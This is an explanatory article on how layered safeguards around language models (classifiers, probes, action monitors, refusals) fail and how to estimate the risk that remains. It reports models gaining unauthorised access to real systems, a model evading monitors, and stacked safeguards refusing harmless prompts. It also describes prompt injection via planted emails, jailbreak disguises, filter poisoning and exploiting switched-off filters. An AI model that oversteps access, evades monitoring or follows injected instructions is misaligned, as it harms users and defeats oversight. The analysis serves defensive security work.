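# When an AI input filter fails: what the main model's own refusals still prevent

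## The layers around a language model and the three harms they guard against

Companies that offer a large language model to customers or staff usually train it to refuse harmful requests and also add safeguards around it: a classifier that checks each prompt, another that checks each answer, rules on which tools the model may use, and monitoring that reviews the record later. Security engineers call this defence in depth, and they hope that if an attack gets past one check, another will stop it. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes the major developers as converging on this approach and cites the safety document for GPT-4, in which OpenAI also conceded that its mitigations remained brittle under some attacks.

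The input filter is a classifier that screens requests before they reach the primary model, which does the requested work. When the filter fails, the primary model may still refuse the request. How much its refusals stop depends on who is attacking and what the attacker needs to happen next.

### One prompt through the system

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that can read their email, draft posts for the company's public accounts and run code on an internal server. An employee asks it to summarise the overnight mail about a delayed product launch, draft a public post about the delay, and run the script that moves the launch date.

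The input filter receives this text before the primary model acts on it. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, combines three signals in its filter: a list of harmless request patterns, a set of rules that match known harmful ones, and Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that detects attempts to manipulate a model. If a request matches the harmless list, the system admits it. Otherwise, if either of the other two checks flags the request, the system rejects it, logs the policy that was triggered, and stops processing. Giving the harmless list precedence reduces false alarms, but it also means the other two checks can't block a harmful request that matches the list.

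Some filters leave the decision to block to the application around them. The classifier in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) only returns scores, and the application then allows the prompt, blocks it, logs it, asks the user for clarification, or sends it to a larger model or a human reviewer. So two companies can run the same filter and get quite different protection from it.

The employee's request passes the filter and reaches the primary model, which has more information than the filter had: the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far and, once it starts the task, the emails themselves. The model can comply, refuse, or do part of the job and decline the rest. A refusal reaches the user as an ordinary reply, often with reasons, and those reasons can cause problems too. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, policy experts describe the model over-explaining its refusal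 to help coordinate fake social media posts, in a way that could have helped the user anticipate how platforms detect them.

The next layer is the output filter, which checks what the primary model produces. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced separate input and output classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier. It assesses the prompt first, then assesses each batch of new text together with the prompt as the model writes its reply, because an answer can look harmless without the question. Human testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. That is about half as many per query, but a rate based on only two cases is uncertain. The two set-ups also guarded different models, though the researchers doubt that this mattered much.

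A further layer applies to actions, such as running the launch-date script. By default, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asks its user to approve each command. Users approve 93% of these requests, which suggests that many have stopped reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a replacement for this system. Reading files, searching them and editing inside the project need no approval. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a second model, which receives only the user's messages and the proposed tool calls. The engineers withhold the agent's own prose so that it cannot persuade the second model to approve a call, and the contents of files and web pages because these may contain hostile instructions. When a call is blocked, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer route. After three denials in a row or twenty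 in total, the session stops and a human is brought in, or the process terminates if no human is available. The launch-date script would probably pass because the employee asked for it by name, but a command that also wiped the old calendar would probably be blocked.

The last layer is monitoring after the fact, which cannot recall a sent email but can lead to a closed account or a better filter. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, lists "offline detection and threat disruption" behind refusals and classifiers. OpenAI also does some monitoring during a task, using classifiers that check Astra's reasoning and actions and can halt the task. A ChatGPT user may then have to review the action before the task continues, but if software is calling the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this monitoring covers all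 of Astra's tool use for outside customers, and that Astra can sometimes evade such monitors when testers tell it to.

### How a filter differs from a refusal

A filter applies a written policy. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the policy is a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules on what to allow. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. Developers generate artificial examples from the rules and train the classifier on them. To change the policy, they edit the rules and retrain the classifier, without changing the primary model.

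A model learns to refuse during training, and its refusals come from the same network that does its other work, such as summarizing emails, rather than from a separate set of rules consulted while it runs. Researchers can't look up which requests a model will refuse, so they have to sample its answers to find out. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) sampled eight answers to every harmful request and counted a request as answered if the model complied even once.

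An operator can turn a filter off in the settings, but a model keeps its refusals until someone retrains the model or replaces it with a helpful-only version, one never trained to refuse.

Some filters are only partly separate from the primary model. Probes, for example, are small classifiers that read the primary model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). A probe is separate software, but it depends on how the primary model has represented the text. To detect cyber misuse of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic runs a probe over all traffic, passes whatever it flags to a separate language model, and uses both verdicts to decide whether to block.

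A filter's contribution is easiest to see where the model's refusals have already failed. In a test that Anthropic reports, 86% of jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) succeeded against Claude without classifiers, and 4.4% succeeded with the first generation of classifiers. Because these attempts were designed to beat the model's training, the 86% figure does not measure how the model responds to harmful requests made in plain words.

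### Thresholds

Most filters produce a score and compare it with a cut-off. Write s(x) for the score of a prompt x, and τ for the threshold; the filter blocks x when s(x) ≥ τ. Two error rates follow:

- False positive rate = P(s(x) ≥ τ, given that x is harmless)
- False negative rate = P(s(x) < τ, given that x is harmful)

Raising τ blocks fewer harmless prompts but lets more harmful ones through, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better classifier.

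Because nearly all traffic is harmless, even tiny false positive rates matter a good deal commercially. Anthropic's first classifiers added refusals on 0.38% of harmless queries, and the newer system refuses 0.05%. Developers therefore tend to fix the false positive rate first and accept the resulting false negative rate. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their exchange classifier so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

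Using two stages can ease the trade-off between false positives and misses. In auto mode, a quick first check with instructions to err towards blocking stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second check, which reasons about whatever the first one flagged, cut false positives to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but it is based on 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped, so the true rate could be well above or below it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes another two-stage design, in which a probe that uses little compute has two thresholds, and inputs that score between them go to a language model that uses more. Widening the gap between the thresholds sends more inputs to the language model, which increases the compute needed.

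Moving the threshold does not help much when the filter's score tracks the wrong thing. Karne wrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness, keeping the aim of each unchanged. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. The filters also missed more of the indirect versions. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless chats, Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones. Karne then loosened the thresholds until the filters flagged 10% of harmless chats, a rate few products could tolerate. Even then, the filters' catch rate was on average 1.7 times as high for requests the model refuses as for requests it answers, and they passed more than a third of the requests that the model refuses when blunt but answers when indirect. These results, which involved no attacker adapting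 to the filter, count against treating a filter and a refusal as two unrelated chances to stop the same request.

Refusals involve a similar trade-off, although nobody sets it numerically. In Anthropic's tests through the programming interface alone, Claude Opus 5 declined 0.09% of harmless requests and gave a harmless response to 96.34% of harmful ones. Adding the consumer product's standing instructions raised these figures to 0.47% and 98.54%. OpenAI has gone further and trained Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky.

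### Who is asking

In direct misuse, the user is the attacker. For example, an employee might tell the company assistant to write malware or to invent customer testimonials for the public account. The request itself is harmful, so both the filter and the primary model have a chance to recognise it.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines indirect prompt injection as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleading the model by placing malicious instructions in the conversation. In the running example, the overnight mail about the launch includes an outsider's email with a paragraph asking the assistant to forward some files. The employee's prompt is harmless, so an input filter that reads only that prompt has nothing to block. The primary model then reads the employee's request and the outsider's paragraph in one context, as what lecture slides from UT Austin call "the same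 kind of tokens".

A model often has little basis for refusing an injected instruction. Staff routinely ask assistants to forward files. An injected request to do the same is harmful because of who made it, and a model trained to recognise dangerous content may find none. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an injected email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email reads like routine follow-up from a personnel department, and in testing it worked 50% of the time with one particular user request. OpenAI adds that filters on incoming text do not usually catch attacks this well developed, because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

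However, OpenAI also says in the same article that most of the attacks on ChatGPT it knows of try to send secrets from a conversation to an outsider, and that most of these fail because safety training makes the agent refuse. So developers can apparently train a model to recognise some injections. OpenAI gives no counts, and its claim covers only the attacks it noticed.

Filters can also be placed where injected text enters. Auto mode includes a probe that scans files, web pages and command output before the agent reads them. When the probe flags text, it adds a warning but still lets the text through, so its value depends on whether the main model heeds the warning. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Simon Willison, a software developer who worries more about injection than about agents' accidents, wrote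 in August 2026 that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem. Every layer was on during the test, so it doesn't show what the models would have refused on their own.

### What must happen after the model complies

OpenAI analyses injection in terms of a source, through which the attacker influences the system, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The company assistant's source is the inbox, and it has at least three sinks: outgoing messages, the public account and the server. These roughly correspond to three harms, which differ in how much more must happen after the primary model complies before the harm occurs.

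Secret data leaks only when it leaves the system and reaches someone with no right to it. An assistant that shows the payroll file to the payroll manager has leaked nothing, but if it puts one line of that file into a web address that an outsider controls, the data has leaked and no later layer can undo it. OpenAI's safeguard against this, Safe Url, checks whether information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, without having to determine whether the instruction was malicious. If so, it asks the user to confirm the transfer or blocks it.

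Disinformation has to reach people and persuade them, so a model that complies with a request for it has only produced a draft. Anthropic tested influence campaigns on simulated social networks, where a model had to find phone numbers and email addresses for its accounts, cope with bans and rate limits, and keep a campaign going for several weeks. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 would need substantial human direction for many steps of a real operation. But a human operator can supply that direction, and anyone who gets the text out of the assistant can paste it in elsewhere, where the company's permissions and monitoring don't apply.

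A malicious action does harm when it takes effect, such as when a command deletes files or moves money. Harmful code in a chat window does nothing until somebody executes it, but an assistant that runs its own code doesn't need anyone else to take that step. Tool permissions can block an action before it runs, but they mostly protect the user's interests. Anthropic lists excess zeal, honest mistakes, prompt injection and the model's own goals as reasons an agent might do something dangerous, but doesn't list a user who wants the damage. Auto mode's classifier checks whether the user authorised the action. In direct misuse the user has authorised it, so a filter aimed at misuse or the model's own refusal probably has to stop it.

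## How an input filter fails and what the primary model then sees

An input filter can let a harmful request through because an attacker disguised the request or tampered with the filter's training data. It can also fail because the operator switched it off by mistake, never connected it to the channel the text came through, or raised its threshold so far that it blocks very little. Depending on the cause, the primary model may receive the harmful request in plain words or in a version written to look innocent.

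### Disguised prompts

Anyone with an account can try to disguise a prompt, so evasion is the most widely available way past a filter. Anthropic describes two broad kinds of disguise that still worked against its classifiers. Some attackers split harmful content into harmless-looking pieces, and others got the model to word its answer so that it looked harmless.

An evasion usually affects one prompt, while the filter keeps screening everyone else's traffic. The exception is a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works across many requests and that people can share. A bounty programme for Anthropic's first classifiers found one. Testers of the newer system spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

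These figures come from the company itself and depend on who did the testing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August disclosures, the blogger thezvi (2026) observes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. Thezvi doubts that even the institute is close to the limit of what attackers could do.

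A disguise works until the developer finds it and updates the filter, which can take a while because a successful evasion raises no alarm. Developers mostly have to find disguises by reviewing past activity with more context than the filter had. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity and identified about 35 biological research efforts that might be concerning. In the five cases it described in detail, users had got around regional restrictions and obscured the purpose of their work. They were working scientists, and Anthropic could not be certain that any of them intended harm. A user can therefore disguise a request by leaving out what the work is for, without using any odd wording.

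### Corrupted filters

Fewer people can corrupt a filter, because they have to influence its training data or alter the finished classifier before the operator installs it. However, developers retrain filters on attacks from live traffic to keep up with new ones, so attackers write some of the training data. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested filters retrained this way and found that poisoning about 1% of the training data produced false negative rates of up to 96%.

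A corrupted filter might fail on all traffic, which the operator would probably notice soon, or only on the requests the attacker cares about. A filter that fails only on those requests can still do well on its usual tests and stay in service for a long time. Reinstalling the same file doesn't help, and retraining on the same data may bring the fault back.

Companies that download a filter from another developer did not choose its training data and usually can't inspect it. One corrupted release could reach every company that installs it.

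### Filters that are switched off

The best documented failure of this kind in 2025 and 2026 happened at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises the account in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). In May 2025 Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers meant to stop them helping anyone build a biological weapon. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors chat with the models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

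The filter failed because of a flag intended only for internal use. The flag switched off both blocking and logging, so nothing reached reviewers. The resulting empty log looks much the same as one from a working filter that found nothing to block.

A switched-off filter lets all the traffic on its route through unchecked, so anyone using that route can benefit, whether or not they know about the fault. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, and many of the vendors had screening too weak to stop even a low-level malicious actor, as Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) also reports. Anthropic concedes that such a person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors before April 2026.

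After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message humans sent during the affected period. Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming (authorised attempts to make a model misbehave). Staff read the 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual use but no clearly concerning misuse.

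The outcome is reassuring, but I don't think it shows that refusals worked, because The Next Web doesn't report how many requests Claude turned down.

The check covered users' requests but not the model's answers. It flagged very few requests outside testing, which suggests that hardly anyone was making the kind of request it was meant to catch.

In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip of a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software call a model directly, and had used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models, which was available to them for about two weeks without the classifiers that block biological content, so they had no such filter to defeat. Thezvi concludes from the two cases that if someone claims to have got around the classifiers,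 there is a good chance that they used a route without them and had no jailbreak.

Developers also switch filters off on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that organisations testing its models' hacking abilities, and some early partners, work with reduced cyber safeguards. In three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, models running this way gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a misconfiguration left a test environment open to the internet. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on the environment's configuration as its single layer of defence. The models' own judgement did not prevent the unauthorised access, although the testers had told them that the environment was simulated.

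Some filter failures may affect only a single request. Microsoft's *Work with OpenAI content filtering in a .NET app* warns that a developer's settings and application design might affect how the filter behaves. In separate guidance, Microsoft advises developers to check the filter's result for an error object, presumably because the model can answer even when the filter has not run properly.

### Text that the filter never receives

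A filter can work as intended and still miss text that doesn't pass through it. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a classifier that checks requests to Claude models for child sexual abuse images, and specifies which parts of a request and response the classifier covers. Other safeguards have to handle the parts it doesn't cover.

For the company assistant that reads email, the most important gap in the filter's coverage is probably the material the assistant fetches while working. An outsider can exploit this gap through indirect prompt injection, as in the 2025 EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. One planted document can affect every user whose assistant opens it. The gap remains until the operator filters that material too, and it doesn't show up in the existing filter's statistics, which cover only the text that filter received.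 To find the gap, the operator has to list every channel through which text reaches the model and check each one.

A user can create a similar gap by splitting a harmful project into requests that are harmless on their own. A filter that assesses each request separately never assesses the project as a whole. The primary model may do better within one conversation because it has the earlier turns, but it loses this advantage if the user spreads the requests across separate sessions or accounts.

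Even within one conversation, attacks that build up over several turns can succeed fairly often. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) ran 420 such attacks in an audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, and 145 (35%) produced the harmful content in full. Some of the systems nearly always refused, so the rate for others must have been well above 35%.

Counting suspicious requests per customer helps somewhat. OpenAI began sorting requests by risk when it introduced GPT-5. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email, and loses access if it continues past a deadline, usually seven days. But a project split into requests that all score low would never build up a record of high-risk requests.

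### Loosened thresholds

Operators loosen filters because false alarms annoy their customers. In a typical complaint on a Microsoft support forum, Rota reported that safe requests kept returning errors, and Varshney, a Microsoft moderator, traced the errors to the built-in content filter (Rota and Varshney, 2026). Security professionals have particular reason to complain because their legitimate work often resembles an attack.

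Microsoft recommends that customers with this problem first configure a custom filter. If that isn't enough, they can apply for "modified content filtering", which may mean more relaxed filtering or annotation only, where the filter labels a request without blocking it. In annotation-only mode, even a filter that labels every request correctly stops nothing unless the customer's application acts on the labels.

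A looser threshold applies to all traffic in the deployment, but it does not help every attacker equally. If the operator raises the threshold from τ₀ to τ₁, the harmful requests that newly get through are those with

τ₀ ≤ s(x) < τ₁

Blunt requests tend to score well above both values, so the filter still blocks most of them. The requests it newly lets through are more likely to be indirect or ambiguous, and Karne's results suggest that the primary model is also more likely to answer these. Loosening the filter slightly may therefore reduce protection more than the change in its overall catch rate implies.

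A filter can also stay loosened indefinitely, because the operator chose to loosen it, so there is no fault to fix, and the complaints that might have prompted a review have stopped. An attacker could even cause the loosening. Huang and colleagues point out that too many false positives may force a filter's operator to accept a lower catch rate.

Human reviewers can have a similar effect without changing the threshold. When Anthropic used automated monitors to look for flaws in its training environments, some reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

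### Plain requests and disguised requests

Suppose an employee explicitly asks the company assistant to write malware. If the input filter is off, the primary model receives the same sentence the filter would have blocked, and it can recognise the request just as well as it could with the filter on. Google Cloud notes that filters act as a barrier but don't directly influence the model's behaviour, so removing one doesn't change the model's tendency to refuse. The same applies to a corrupted filter that lets explicit requests through.

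But the employee may not stop at the first refusal. While the filter works, an attacker has to write a prompt that gets past it, persuades the model and still produces a useful answer. These aims can conflict. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks cut a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%. Others did less damage, and Anthropic worries that attackers will find ways to disguise prompts while preserving more of the model's ability.

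Once the filter is off, the attacker can drop any disguise used only to fool it and recover any accuracy lost to that disguise. They can also use approaches that the filter would have caught, and if logging is off as well, they can retry without much risk of losing the account. The model's refusal rate on plain requests is therefore a poor guide to how often it would refuse a determined attacker. Most of the jailbreak attempts in Anthropic's test without classifiers succeeded. An attacker has to realise that the filter is off to take full advantage, but a few test prompts might be enough to find out.

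A disguised request is harder for the primary model to catch, because the model reads the same text that fooled the filter, and the two may well fail together. But the model has to work out what the user is asking for before it can answer usefully, whereas the filter can miss the hidden meaning altogether. The model may therefore represent the harmful content internally and still comply.

Probes take advantage of this by reading those internal representations. Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output. In its tests, the probe and the external classifier each caught things the other missed.

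Probes are less obviously useful when the user has hidden a purpose, because neither the filter nor the model has the information that makes the request harmful. The biologists in Anthropic's case studies could ask real technical questions, which the model could understand without any information about what the answers were for. Split projects and instructions planted in an email raise much the same difficulty.

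Palo Alto Networks, a security company, tested several commercial filters and concluded that output filters may not reliably catch harmful content when the model's own alignment is insufficient to prevent it.

### Finding and repairing a failed filter

The simplest way to check a filter is to send it prompts that it should block. The operator has to send them through every live route, including internal tools and contractor platforms, and confirm that each one is blocked and logged. A single such prompt sent through Anthropic's feedback platforms in May 2025 would probably have exposed the eleven-month gap. Anthropic had not considered those platforms as a source of risk in its first risk report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, so presumably nobody had listed them as routes to test.

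The primary model's refusals can hide a filter failure from this check. If the filter is not running and the model declines the test prompt, the tester sees a refusal and may conclude that the filter works. The tester therefore needs the filter's own verdict. Microsoft tells developers to check the field that gives the reason a reply ended, which shows whether the filter intervened. Testers can also run the same prompts against the model alone and against the finished product, as the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy did, and treat the difference as the protection that the outer layers add.

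Testing with known bad prompts is a good way to detect a filter that is off, and adding borderline and harmless requests can also show whether its threshold has moved. These tests are much less useful against a new disguise, or against corruption that affects only requests the tester hasn't thought of. To address corruption, an operator can record the source of each batch of training data, keep earlier versions of the filter for comparison, and check a downloaded filter against the publisher's checksum, a short code computed from the file. A matching checksum shows that nobody altered the file after publication, but not that the publisher's training data was clean.

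Repair can be quick once someone has found the fault. Anthropic contained the stolen-key incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for several weeks. Anthropic had to review everything that had passed through in that time, which was possible only because it still had the raw transcripts.

Anthropic is now building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, and it asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that their test environments are sealed. After the eleven-month gap, it also thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. According to Clubic, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible".

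Operators usually repair an evaded filter by retraining it on the disguises that got through. Retraining quickly reduces how long each disguise works, but leaves less time to check the new examples for poisoned ones.

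## How to calculate the risk that remains when one layer fails

An operator who discovers that a filter has been off for a month needs to estimate how many harmful requests succeeded that the filter would have stopped. The filter's usual block rate isn't enough to estimate this, because the main model might have refused most of what the filter would have blocked. The operator needs to know how often each layer fails and how often both fail on the same prompts.

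### Two failure rates and their overlap

Suppose a tester takes a fixed set of harmful prompts and runs each one twice, once through the filter and once through the primary model with no filter in front of it. Three numbers describe the results:

- p₁ is the share of the prompts that the filter misses.
- p₂ is the share of the prompts that the model complies with.
- ρ (rho) is the co-failure correlation, which measures how strongly the filter's misses and the model's compliance fall on the same prompts. It is zero if they are unrelated and positive if they overlap more than chance would produce.

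The share of prompts on which both layers fail is then

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is √(p(1−p)), so the square root in the formula is the product of the two layers' standard deviations. Multiplying it by ρ gives the overlap beyond chance. The formula is exact for any two yes-or-no outcomes. Anyone who just multiplies the two layers' failure rates is assuming that ρ is zero, often without checking.

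If p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.1, the square root is 0.12. Out of 1,000 harmful prompts, the filter misses 200 and the model would comply with 100. If the failures are unrelated, both layers fail on 20 prompts, a rate of 0.02. If ρ = 0.5, the rate is 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08, or 80 prompts. The model then complies with 40% of the prompts the filter missed, compared with 10% of all harmful prompts.

If the filter stops working altogether, p₁ = 1. The correlation term disappears because 1 − p₁ = 0, and the rate is 0.10 whatever ρ was. That is five times the earlier rate if the failures were unrelated (ρ = 0), but only 25% higher if ρ was 0.5.

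| ρ | Both layers fail | Share of the filter's misses that the model answers | Rate with the filter gone | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 10% | 0.10 | 5 times |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 25% | 0.10 | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 40% | 0.10 | 1.25 times |
| 0.67 | 0.10 | 50% | 0.10 | none |

With ρ = 0.5, the filter's failure adds less risk because the working filter stopped only 20 of the 100 prompts that the model would have answered. A small increase therefore doesn't show that the system is well protected.

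The table stops at 0.67 because ρ can't go any higher with these failure rates. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives the upper limit, which for p₂ ≤ p₁ is

ρ_max = √(p₂(1−p₁) / (p₁(1−p₂)))

At that limit, the filter blocks only prompts that the model would have refused anyway. Because the limit changes with the filter's threshold, a correlation measured at one threshold may not hold at another. If the operator loosens the filter until it misses half of all harmful prompts, ρ_max falls to 0.33, so the earlier value of 0.5 is no longer possible and the tester has to measure the correlation again.

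The formula also covers partial failures if the tester applies it only to the prompts that the failure affects. For requests that a corrupted filter ignores, p₁ is close to 1, even if the overall p₁ has hardly changed. A disguise that reliably gets past the filter also brings p₁ close to 1, and p₂ should then be the rate at which the model complies with disguised prompts.

### What losing the filter does to p₂

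So far the calculation assumes that attackers send the same prompts before and after the filter fails. If they notice the failure, they can change their prompts, and p₂ changes too.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) shows how much p₂ can vary with the type of attack. The researchers attacked two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat, using 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Both models date from 2023, so the study is evidence about how layers combine, not about how often current products fail. With no safeguard in place, Vicuna gave harmful answers to 7% of the requests when they were worded plainly. The figure rose to 32% when the researchers attached the same precomputed text to every request, and to 74% when they ran a search that adapted each prompt to the model.

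Once the filter fails, attackers can send either plain requests, which the model refuses most often, or prompts written to get past the model alone. The relevant p₂ is the highest one they can achieve. If adapting to the model raises p₂ in the worked example from 0.1 to 0.5, the success rate without the filter is also 0.5. That is 25 times the original rate if it was 0.02, or about six times if it was 0.08.

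One safeguard in the study, a filter that flags improbable-looking text, blocked every prompt containing the fixed text, which succeeded 32% of the time without the filter. It blocked none of the adapted prompts. Switching the filter off would therefore make little difference against attackers who adapt, but attackers who copied the fixed text would succeed about a third of the time.

The true p₂ can be higher than the rate measured even in an adaptive attack, because the tester's search may not have been very good. The search against Llama-2 with no safeguard succeeded on about 15% of behaviours. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the bare model the prompts they had found while attacking a different safeguard, 42% worked.

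### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around each model. One was a guard model, a classifier trained to recognise harmful prompts and answers. They also used two probes, two filters that look at surface features of the text, a standing instruction that encourages refusal, and a wrapper that sends several altered copies of each prompt and takes a majority vote over the answers. They then separated three quantities that researchers tend to run together:

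- *Behaviour-level co-vulnerability* is whether the same harmful behaviours get past two safeguards when the attacker can write a different prompt for each.
- *Prompt-level co-failure* is whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt, which is what the formula needs.
- *Assembled-stack residual* is how often an attacker succeeds against all the layers working together.

A high value for one doesn't imply a high value for the others. For example, two safeguards might both let through requests for malware, but each would catch the specific prompts that the other missed. The researchers acknowledge that an earlier version of their paper described defences as failing "on the same inputs" when the inputs differed.

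To measure behaviour-level co-vulnerability, they attacked each safeguard separately and recorded which behaviours got through. Excluding the guard model, the correlations between pairs of safeguards on Vicuna ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These correlations are not strong evidence of shared blind spots, because repeating the same attack on Vicuna with no safeguard produced similar ones. Across three such runs, the average correlation between pairs of runs was 0.620. No pair of safeguards exceeded that average by more than 0.026, while the three estimates behind it differed by up to 0.094.

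So most of the apparent overlap between safeguards probably arises because some behaviours are easier to get out of a model than others. In the researchers' statistical model, the behaviour under attack accounted for 69% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded. Once they controlled for difficulty, the average correlation between safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171. On Llama-2, the attack succeeded too rarely to give a stable baseline, and difficulty explained only about a third of the correlation. The safeguards were not independent on either model, but the experiment can't establish that they failed together because they work in similar ways.

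Using 0.62 as ρ in the formula would be a mistake because the number comes from comparing two runs of an attack with different prompts. The study also counts a safeguard as beaten only if a harmful answer comes out, so its correlations between safeguards already include the model's own behaviour.

The prompt-level test is closer to what an operator needs. The researchers pooled 800 prompts from all their searches and sent every one to every safeguard. On Vicuna, the guard model blocked 786 and missed 14. Vicuna gave harmful answers to about 11 of those 14 and to 73.5% of the full 800, so the prompts the guard missed were about as likely to get a harmful answer as prompts picked at random from the pool. That corresponds to a ρ close to zero, though the estimate is very rough with only 14 misses.

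On Llama-2, one of the probes blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts but added little protection, because almost all of those prompts would have failed anyway. As a result, outcomes with and without the probe had a correlation of 0.965. In the terms used above, ρ was near its maximum. Karne's results, from newer models, show a similar pattern.

### What happens when the layers work together

An operator who has tested each layer separately can estimate how they will perform together by counting the behaviours that got past every layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this estimate with attacks on the assembled system. With all seven safeguards around Vicuna, the attack succeeded on 2% of behaviours, about what they had estimated, but the guard model accounted for nearly all of the protection. Without the guard, the estimated success rate was 47% and the measured rate was 57%. The best of the remaining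 six safeguards allowed 65% on its own, so adding the other five lowered the rate by less than half as much as estimated. None of the four pairs of safeguards they tested did better than its stronger member alone.

*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) found that stage-by-stage attacks succeeded far more often than conventional attacks on the same pipeline.

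The guard model's effectiveness depended heavily on the attack. Against the original search, it cut the attack success rate on Vicuna from 0.74 to 0.03. The researchers then tried a second kind of attack, in which another language model rewrote the requests. This attack succeeded at a rate of 0.22 with no safeguard and 0.19 with the guard, so the guard seems to have helped little against it, though the comparison is loose because the two rates come from separate searches. The second attack tried about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts as the first, so extra attempts can't explain why it did better against the guard.

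Combining layers can also increase false refusals. When the researchers tested seven safeguards separately on 100 harmless prompts, at least one safeguard refused 60 of them, so the predicted false refusal rate for the combined system was 0.60. The combined system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. Some layers change the prompt or the model's instructions, and later layers then respond to the altered version. On a separate set of 400 harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts, the system refused 398. An operator who responds to a failed filter by adding several more could end up with a product that refuses most harmless requests.

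### Whether different classifiers miss the same inputs

Operators often hope to lower ρ by combining different kinds of classifiers. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared a simple classifier based on word frequencies with a small neural network. On prompts from familiar sources, only 23% of the two classifiers' errors overlapped, and the researchers concluded that the two fail on largely different inputs.

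However, each classifier was wrong on only about 4% of these prompts. If their errors had been independent, the overlap would have been between 2% and 4%, depending on the counting method. The actual overlap of 23% still leaves many errors for a second classifier to catch, but it is several times higher than that.

The order of the layers mattered more. Majhi and colleagues built a pipeline in which the neural network received only the prompts that a first classifier, which needed less compute, scored with low confidence. On attacks from unfamiliar sources, the first classifier let through 72% with high confidence, so the network never received them. When the network received every attack, it caught 97.5%. The joint formula assumes that both layers examine every prompt. A main model has an advantage over a second-stage classifier like this one because it processes every prompt the filter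 lets through, regardless of the filter's confidence.

Yang tested checks on 1,119 actions proposed by agents, 560 of which should have been blocked. Some checks were "judges", general-purpose language models that read each action and gave a verdict. Two judges that each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions both missed the same 5.2%, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. When Yang paired one of these judges with a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules, which missed 13.4% on its own, both missed the same 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

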